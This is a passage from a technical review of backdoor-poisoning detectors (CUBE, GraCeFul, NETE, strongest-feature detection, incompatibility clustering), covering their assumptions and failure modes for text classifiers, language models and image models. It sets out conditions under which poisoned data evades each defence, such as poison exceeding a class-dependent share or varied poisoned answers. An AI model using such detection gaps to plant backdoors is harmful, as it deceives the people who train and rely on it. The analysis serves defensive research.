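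Wu and colleagues attribute the clear separation to the frequency transform, because earlier work found that models learn backdoors faster in the low frequencies. But a properly scaled DCT only rotates the data, so it leaves every distance and angle unchanged. Any benefit must come from discarding the higher frequencies, and they don't test whether the original gradients would separate just as well.

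The attacker's answer may be a simpler explanation. Apart from a scaling factor, the gradient of the final matrix for one example is

$$G=\sum_t (p_t-e_t)\,h_t^{\top},$$

where $t$ runs over the tokens of the answer, $p_t$ holds the model's probabilities for the next token, $e_t$ is 1 for the token that actually comes next and 0 for all others, and $h_t$ is the feature vector. Each row of $G$ belongs to one token of the vocabulary. The clean answers average only about five tokens, and every poisoned answer ends with the same sentence about a link. The poisoned gradients should therefore all have large values in the rows for the tokens of that sentence, whatever the trigger is.

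If so, GraCeFul mainly detects the repeated answer, which a search for repeated phrases could also find. Consistent with this, the ASR after filtering was between 60% and 99% when Wu and colleagues took the gradients from the model's first layer, far from the output. They instead attribute this result to differences in frequency being stronger in deeper layers.

According to its paper, GraCeFul could in theory defend against any backdoor. The paper's tests don't include syntax or style triggers, or an attack that gives each poisoned example a different answer. If GraCeFul detects poisoned examples by their repeated answer, it should still work against style triggers but might fail when the answers vary.

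### When the smaller group is the wrong one

Both methods replace the threshold with the rule that the smaller group is poisoned, so failures of that rule matter as much as a badly set threshold would.

For CUBE, the poisoned texts only have to outnumber the clean ones within the target label. Suppose that a dataset has $K$ equally large classes, and the attacker picks a share $\gamma$ of all texts at random, adds the trigger and gives them the target label. The target label then covers $\gamma N$ poisoned texts and $(1-\gamma)N/K$ clean ones, so the poisoned group is larger once

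$$\gamma>\frac{1}{K+1}.$$

The limit on the share of poisoned texts is 33% with two classes and 20% with four, so Cui and colleagues' tests at 10% were below it. The limit falls to 9% with ten classes and 1% with 100. Above it, CUBE would delete the target label's clean texts and keep the poisoned ones, even if its clustering were perfect.

The limit falls further if the clean texts form several clusters. Such clustering probably explains why CUBE deleted so much clean data from the question-answering datasets. Wu and colleagues' plots of CUBE's features show clean examples in two distant clusters, and a rule that keeps only the largest cluster deletes one of them.

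GraCeFul compares groups across the whole dataset because free-text answers have no labels. As long as the clean examples stay together, the poisoned group would be the larger one only if it made up more than half of the dataset. On WebQA, GraCeFul kept the ASR at zero as the poison fraction rose, but accuracy fell sharply once more than 30% of the data was poisoned. Wu and colleagues attribute this drop to having fewer clean examples left for training. This is plausible because CUBE left about as many clean WebQA examples in the table above, and accuracy was only 39%.

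Clean examples may be harder to keep together outside these tests. Each of the four datasets contains one kind of question in one fixed format, whereas collections for instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, often mix conversation, mathematics and code. If code differs from prose more than poisoned answers differ from clean ones, GraCeFul could split the data into code and everything else, then delete the code and keep the poisoned examples.

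A fixed number of groups can also cause clean samples to be deleted when nothing is poisoned. If the two poisoned points are removed from the five-point example above, the algorithm stops at {0, 1} and {3} and deletes a clean sample. Wu and colleagues don't report how much GraCeFul deletes from an unpoisoned dataset. CUBE has an advantage here because HDBSCAN can return a single cluster if the user allows it.

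Several backdoors in one dataset create the opposite problem. Suppose another attacker adds a sample at 30. Merging proceeds as before but now stops after joining {0, 1, 3} with {10, 12}, because only that group and {30} are left. GraCeFul would delete the sample at 30 and keep the first attacker's samples. CUBE could remove both attackers' samples, since it deletes every cluster except the largest for each label. Neither paper tests this case.

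### Judging each text on its own

Peng, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Samples Detection Based on Perturbation Discrepancy Consistency in Pre-trained Language Models*, avoid the smaller-group rule by scoring every text separately. Their method, NETE, needs no clean samples and no model trained on the suspect data. It takes a ready-made language model such as GPT-2, replaces about 10% of a text's words at random with plausible alternatives, and repeats this to get $M$ altered versions $\tilde x_j$. The basic measurement is the average drop in log probability:

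$$d(x)=\log p(x)-\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\log p(\tilde x_j).$$

Peng and colleagues found that the drop is smaller for poisoned texts than for clean ones. A plausible reason is that people choose words that fit together, so a random replacement usually makes the text less likely. A text that contains "cf" for no reason is already unlikely, and replacing "cf" may make it more likely. This explains the smaller drop better for rare-word triggers than for fluent added sentences. However, Peng and colleagues report the same pattern for word, sentence, syntax and style triggers in Yelp reviews.

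Suppose the log probability of a clean text falls from −40 to an average of −55, and that of a poisoned text falls from −60 to −66. The drops are 15 and 6, so a threshold of 10 would separate the two. NETE turns these drops into a curvature score and flags the texts below a threshold. It doesn't cluster the texts, so it doesn't identify a poisoned group.

Peng and colleagues report that, on four standard attacks and five attacks on large language models, NETE outperforms earlier detectors that need neither training nor access to the poisoned model. NETE works without clean data, but a defender still needs a way to set the threshold. An automatic rule such as Otsu's method could set it, but would also split an unpoisoned dataset in two.

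Detectors that check inputs to a finished model often use clean data to set a threshold. Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, score each word by the attention it receives in the model and its influence on the prediction. They set the threshold at a percentile of the scores from clean validation texts. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) likewise evaluates its detectors at a fixed false-positive rate on clean data.

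### Very rare poison

The main tests of CUBE and GraCeFul used a 10% poisoning rate, while the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments were a tiny fraction of the data. There appears to be no published test of either method on pretraining or instruction-tuning data with such a small fraction of poison.

The closest evidence comes from a classifier. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) tested CUBE on film reviews against six attacks that changed the label and poisoned 0.3% of the data. CUBE lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by only two to six points. For the strongest attack, the ASR fell from 95.6% to 92.2%. Two of the six attacks had an ASR of about 26% before CUBE was applied, close to the roughly 20% that Cui and colleagues measured without any poison, so there was little backdoor effect to remove. The other four started with ASRs between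 53% and 96% and remained almost as effective after CUBE.

In the version of the dataset that Cui and colleagues used, 0.3% is about 21 reviews. HDBSCAN may absorb such a small group into a large cluster of clean reviews. CUBE deletes reviews that HDBSCAN leaves unassigned, so the high remaining ASR suggests that most of the poisoned reviews ended up in the cluster that CUBE kept.

Agglomerative clustering also requires a lot of computation on large datasets, because the standard method compares every pair of samples. A dataset of 5,000 samples has about 12.5 million pairs, and a dataset of a million has about 500 billion.

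Scoring each text separately avoids both problems, since a poisoned text's score doesn't depend on how many other poisoned texts there are. But when poison is this rare, even a low false positive rate means most flagged texts are clean.

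## Incompatibility clustering and what the data alone can reveal

Every detector so far assumes something about the data or the attack, such as that most samples are clean, that poisoned samples share a trigger, or that a network learns poisoned samples faster than clean ones. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues explain why no detector can work without an assumption. They propose assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the dataset, which is harder for an attacker to avoid. An older method, incompatibility clustering, assumes that training on clean samples does not improve a model's performance on poisoned ones, or vice versa.

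### Identical data with different histories

Suppose a collection of pet photographs includes 50 cats in hats, all labelled "cat". In one case, owners dressed up their cats and uploaded the pictures. In another, an attacker uploaded the same 50 files so that models would associate hats with cats. The two datasets are identical, so any detector has to treat them the same way. If it flags the 50 photographs with probability q, its false positive rate on them is q in the first case and its true positive rate on them is q in the second, however much computing power it uses.

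Khaddaj and colleagues tested this trigger by pasting computer-generated hats onto ImageNet's cat pictures without changing the labels. Adding a hat to a picture from another class then pushed the model's prediction towards "cat". Some triggers exist without any tampering. A small picture of a tennis ball can make a model trained on the unaltered ImageNet predict "tennis ball". Earlier work found that antlers have a similar effect for "deer" on CIFAR-10.

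A defender can get around the argument with information from outside the dataset, such as a record of who uploaded each file. The frozen encoder in Dey and Islam's audit also supplies outside information, because it learned from other images what a dog looks like. Without such information, the defender has to assume something.

### Why knowing the clean data is not enough

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves that even perfect knowledge of clean data doesn't remove the need for an assumption about the attack. It considers only whether a dataset is poisoned, which is easier than finding the poisoned samples. The detector is given the whole training set and the exact probability distribution of clean samples, but not the distribution of poisoned ones. If the number of possible samples is infinite,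 then for every detector there is some combination of clean data and attack against which it does no better than chance.

Suppose that clean images are drawn evenly from a huge set of possible images, and the attacker secretly draws from only half of that set. Every poisoned image could also have been drawn as a clean one. The attacker's preference can be detected only when images start to repeat, which takes about as many samples as the square root of the number of possible images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, so the number of samples needed has about 3,700 digits.

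This is a worst case, and an attack like the one in the example might not plant a working backdoor. Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can still work in specific scenarios. They also criticise the evaluations of almost all existing defences for covering only backdoored models and leaving out false alarms on clean ones.

Another limit is the amount of computation that detection requires. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) considers a simple detector that compares a dataset's statistics with those of the clean data. If an attack changes how two features occur together but leaves each one's own distribution intact, the detector has to check pairs of features. A CIFAR-10 image has 4.7 million pairs of values and 4.8 billion triples, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of features the attack changes jointly.

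### The backdoor as the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an input, such as having a sticker. To measure its strength, they look at the margin, which is the model's score for an image's given label minus its highest score for any other label. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the average margin on images with feature $\phi$ when the training set contains exactly $k$ other images with that feature. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more such image:

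$$s_\phi(k)=g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k).$$

A rare dog breed is a strong feature because each additional picture makes the model noticeably better at recognising the breed, while sky and grass are weak features.

Now suppose that $p$ images carry the trigger, and that each model trains on a random share $\alpha$ of the dataset. The assumption is that, for some $\delta>0$,

$$s_{\text{trigger}}(\alpha p)\ \ge\ s_\phi(\alpha p)+\delta$$

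for every other feature $\phi$ that also occurs in $p$ images.

The main argument for this assumption is that it is tied to the attack's success. A model trained without poisoned images has a low margin for the attacker's label on triggered images. The margin is high when the training set includes all $p$ poisoned images, so it must rise quickly at some point as they are added. If some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and the defender would have no reason to flag the attacker's trigger first.

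However, the assumption requires the margin to rise quickly at $\alpha p$, and the fast rise could be anywhere between 0 and $p$. In one test with 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, half of the poison was enough for a complete backdoor, so adding more changed nothing and the measured strength was close to zero. Ranking images by that strength gave an AUROC of only 0.61. Khaddaj and colleagues then trained on 30% of the data instead of 50%, and the AUROC rose to 0.99. A defender could not have used the low AUROC as a warning, because calculating it requires knowing which images are poisoned.

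### Finding the strongest feature with 100,000 models

The defender doesn't know which feature to measure, so the method estimates the strength of all of them at once. It trains 100,000 small networks on random subsets of the data and fits a datamodel for each image, which predicts the image's margin from the list of images in the training subset. The result is a table of influences, where $W_{ij}$ is the amount by which training on image $j$ raises the margin on image $i$. For a group $G$ of $p$ images out of $n$, the strength of the feature they share is approximately

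$$\frac1p\sum_{i\in G}\Big(\frac1p\sum_{j\in G}W_{ij}-\frac1{n-p}\sum_{j\notin G}W_{ij}\Big).$$

This is how much the group's images help one another, minus how much the other images help them.

To illustrate the formula with the six stop-sign photographs, suppose the two stickered ones raise each other's margins by 3, any two clean ones raise each other's by 1, and a clean one and a stickered one lower each other's by 0.5. A photograph's effect on itself doesn't count.

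| Group of two | Estimated strength |
|---|---|
| both poisoned | 2.00 |
| both clean | 0.25 |
| one of each | −0.75 |

The poisoned pair scores highest. Khaddaj and colleagues prove that the poisoned images are the highest-scoring group of their size if the trigger's lead $\delta$ is large enough compared with the datamodels' error. This condition is hard to meet because a group that swaps one poisoned image for a clean one has almost the same strength. Unless the definition of a feature excludes such groups, the lead is tiny and the datamodels must be extremely accurate.

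The guarantee also requires knowing $p$ and finding the exact best group. Finding that group is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case, and a commercial solver took several days on a simplified version. The method instead tries ten group sizes from 10 to 5,120, starts from 1,000 random groups of each size, and swaps images in and out as long as that raises the total. An image scores highly if it often ends up in the final groups, and small groups count more.

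The defender then deletes the 10% of images with the highest scores. This is a hand-set threshold, and Khaddaj and colleagues raised it to 20% for the test in which the assumption had failed. At the lowest poison fraction they tested, 1.5%, deleting 10% of CIFAR-10 removes at least 4,250 clean images along with at most 750 poisoned ones.

The scores had an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.96 in eight tests on CIFAR-10. The attack success rate after retraining was at most 3.6%, and clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. Training the 100,000 networks for one test took about a day on 16 graphics cards.

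### Replies to the strongest-feature assumption

Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, object that attackers may always find a way to violate an added assumption, and that the guaranteed version takes exponential time in the worst case. Their own test runs in polynomial time and relies on the argument that an attack can work only if the poisoned data depends statistically on the clean data. They claim the test does better than guessing against any attacker, even one with unlimited computing power.

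This seems to contradict Pichler and colleagues' result, but the two may be compatible, because Pichler and colleagues' attacker only has to change the data's distribution, not plant a working backdoor. Esfandiari and colleagues also start from a source that was clean at some point, so their test doesn't help a defender who never had a clean version.

*TraceGuard* (2026) is closer to Khaddaj and colleagues' position. It argues that attackers have repeatedly suppressed the differences that detectors measure, so detectors should look for properties that attackers can't suppress without substantially weakening their attacks.

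### Incompatibility

Jin, Sun and Rinard (2021), in *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks*, compare groups of samples by whether training on one helps with the other. Let $\epsilon(S\mid T)$ be the average error on group $S$ of a model trained on a random share of $S$ and $T$ combined, and $\epsilon(S)$ the error when the model trains on a share of $S$ alone. Group $T$ is incompatible with $S$ if

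$$\epsilon(S)\le\epsilon(S\mid T),$$

so that adding $T$ does not reduce the error on $S$. META-SIFT looks for a split in which one part predicts the other badly, while incompatibility only requires that neither part improves the results on the other.

The theorem assumes that clean and poisoned data are completely incompatible, which means that no subset of one helps with any subset of the other. It proves that if $G$ is a smallest group with the lowest possible error $\epsilon(G)$, then $G$ is either all clean or all poisoned. The proof is short. Suppose $G$ has a clean part $U$ and a poisoned part $V$. Then

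$$|G|\,\epsilon(G)=|U|\,\epsilon(U\mid V)+|V|\,\epsilon(V\mid U)\ \ge\ |U|\,\epsilon(U)+|V|\,\epsilon(V).$$

The average error of the two parts on their own is therefore no more than the error of the whole group. So at least one part has an error no greater than the whole group's, and since that part is smaller, this contradicts the choice of $G$.

The theorem is weaker than it seems, because the smallest best group may be a single image, which is trivially all clean or all poisoned. A model trained on one image will normally classify that image correctly. The practical algorithm avoids this problem by fixing the group size, but then the theorem no longer applies, because its proof depends on being able to choose a smaller group.

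Jin and colleagues also prove that one attack on a linear classifier satisfies complete incompatibility. For neural networks, they tested the property on CIFAR-10, where adding poison generally lowered accuracy on the clean data as a whole. In clean-label attacks, however, it raised accuracy on clean images of the target class, because the altered bird images still showed birds. Complete incompatibility therefore fails for clean-label attacks, since the poison helps a subset of the clean data.

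### Splitting and voting

The splitting algorithm builds one group at a time:

1. Train a network briefly on a random quarter of the current group, which at first is the whole dataset.
2. Calculate the loss on every sample and keep those with the lowest loss as the new group.
3. Repeat with a smaller group each time, until it holds about 12% of CIFAR-10.
4. Set that group aside and start again on the remaining data, until there are eight groups.

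The groups then vote on one another. In the theoretical version, a model trained on each group votes for every group in which it predicts the given label for more than half of the samples. Each vote is weighted by the size of the voter's group, and a group is judged clean if it gets more than half of the total weight. Jin and colleagues prove that this identifies every group correctly under three conditions: no group mixes clean and poisoned samples, models trained on clean groups predict the given labels more than half the time on other clean groups and at most half the time on poisoned ones, and at least half of the dataset is clean.

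The method repeats the splitting three times, and the resulting 24 models vote on individual samples. A sample stays if the most common prediction matches its label, or if its loss is in the lower half of its class. On CIFAR-10, a final training run then updates the selection and recovers some wrongly rejected images. The defender doesn't need clean data or need to know the poison fraction, but the number of groups and the other settings are fixed in advance.

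### What incompatibility clustering achieved

Jin and colleagues ran 165 tests of their defence on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, poisoning 5%, 10% or 20% of a class in most of them. They counted the defence as successful if adding the trigger changed fewer than 1% of test predictions from right to wrong, which was the case in 134 tests. But their detailed results show that 29 of the attacks changed fewer than 1% of predictions even without a defence. Without those 29, the defence stopped 105 of 136 working attacks.

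Incompatibility clustering did best on small patches with changed labels, succeeding in 22 of 24 tests on CIFAR-10, compared with five for the best of three older defences. Larger pictures such as a peace sign were harder, and it succeeded in 12 of 24 tests. For one pair of traffic signs, it apparently missed every poisoned image at all three poison levels. It succeeded in 20 of 24 tests against an attacker who first ran the splitting algorithm to choose which images to poison.

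The method sometimes produced a safe model without finding most of the poison. In one clean-label test it missed 732 of 1,000 poisoned images, yet the attack's success rate fell from 68.0% to 0.4%.

Khaddaj and colleagues compared incompatibility clustering with their own method, using an implementation that Jin and colleagues supplied. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) after retraining.

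| Attack on CIFAR-10 | No defence | Spectral signatures | Incompatibility clustering | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels (four tests) | 50–99% | 10–96% | 0.6–0.8% | 0.8–2.3% |
| Clean-label, with images made harder to recognise (two tests) | 16–59% | 0.7–0.8% | 0.7% | 0.8–0.9% |
| Clean-label, patch only (two tests) | 26–51% | 9–25% | 10–26% | 3.4–3.6% |

Incompatibility clustering is slightly better in the first six tests and trains far fewer networks. It does much worse on the last two, as expected from its assumption, because a bird with a patch is otherwise an ordinary bird, and training on it helps the network recognize clean birds.

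### Weak backdoors and poisoned majorities

A backdoor with a low ASR can still be the strongest feature of its size. In the weakest of Khaddaj and colleagues' attacks, the ASR was only 16% without a defence, but the trigger's measured strength identified the poisoned images with an AUROC of 0.999. A high ASR also doesn't guarantee a backdoor is easy to find. *BAN* (2024), which examines finished models, found BadNets features harder to isolate than those of newer attacks, even in a network with an ASR of 99.7%. Its measure of prominence differs from Khaddaj and colleagues' measure of strength, so this is only indirect evidence about their assumption.

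Incompatibility clustering has a different problem when poison is rare. The theorem requires a purely poisoned group, but the method's groups on CIFAR-10 hold about 6,000 images each, so 250 poisoned images can't fill one. The vote can still work if the poison ends up in a few groups, because the models trained on the other groups outvote the models trained on those.

If most of a class is poisoned, the rule that keeps the lower-loss half of each class must keep some poisoned images. In a class with 500 clean and 1,000 poisoned images, it keeps at least 750, of which at least 250 are poisoned. The final training run might remove them, but Jin and colleagues never tested the defence on CIFAR-10 with more than a fifth of a class poisoned. The strongest-feature method does not need a clean majority in each class, but it has difficulty with large amounts of poison because each additional poisoned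 image then matters less, as in the test that failed at 5%.

### Watermarks and rare breeds

Suppose many horse photographs in a dataset come from one website and carry its watermark. This dataset could be identical to one poisoned by a patch-only clean-label attack, so the last row of the table also indicates how the two methods would treat it. The strongest-feature method would probably flag the watermarked horses, and incompatibility clustering would probably keep many of them. Keeping them preserves good photographs of horses, but anyone could then paste the watermark onto a car and perhaps get the model to classify it as a horse. A defender who finds the watermark can crop it out, which keeps the photographs without this risk.

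Removing images of a rare dog breed is more worrying, because nothing is wrong with them and the model needs them. Khaddaj and colleagues use such a breed as an example of a strong feature, so their method might delete its images. Even on an unpoisoned dataset, the method would remove the top 10%, which would probably include small groups of unusual but learnable images.

Incompatibility clustering could delete the same dogs for a different reason. If training on other breeds doesn't help the models classify this one, most of the 24 models will misclassify it and vote against its label. The method deleted about 3,700 clean CIFAR-10 images in a typical test, whether the attacker had poisoned 250 images or 1,000. In one test it found 248 of 250 poisoned images and deleted 3,787 clean ones, so about 94% of what it deleted was clean. Jin and colleagues don't report which clean images these were.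 Since the number of clean images deleted hardly depends on the attack, they are probably images that are hard to classify, including some rare ones.

Han and colleagues argue that researchers should judge defences by how much data they discard as well as by the attack success rate (ASR). But a defence that discards little data can still remove most of a small group. If a dog breed makes up 0.2% of the test images, a model can misclassify every image of that breed while overall accuracy falls by no more than 0.2 percentage points. Someone who knows dogs could spot the breed among the flagged images before the defender deletes them.
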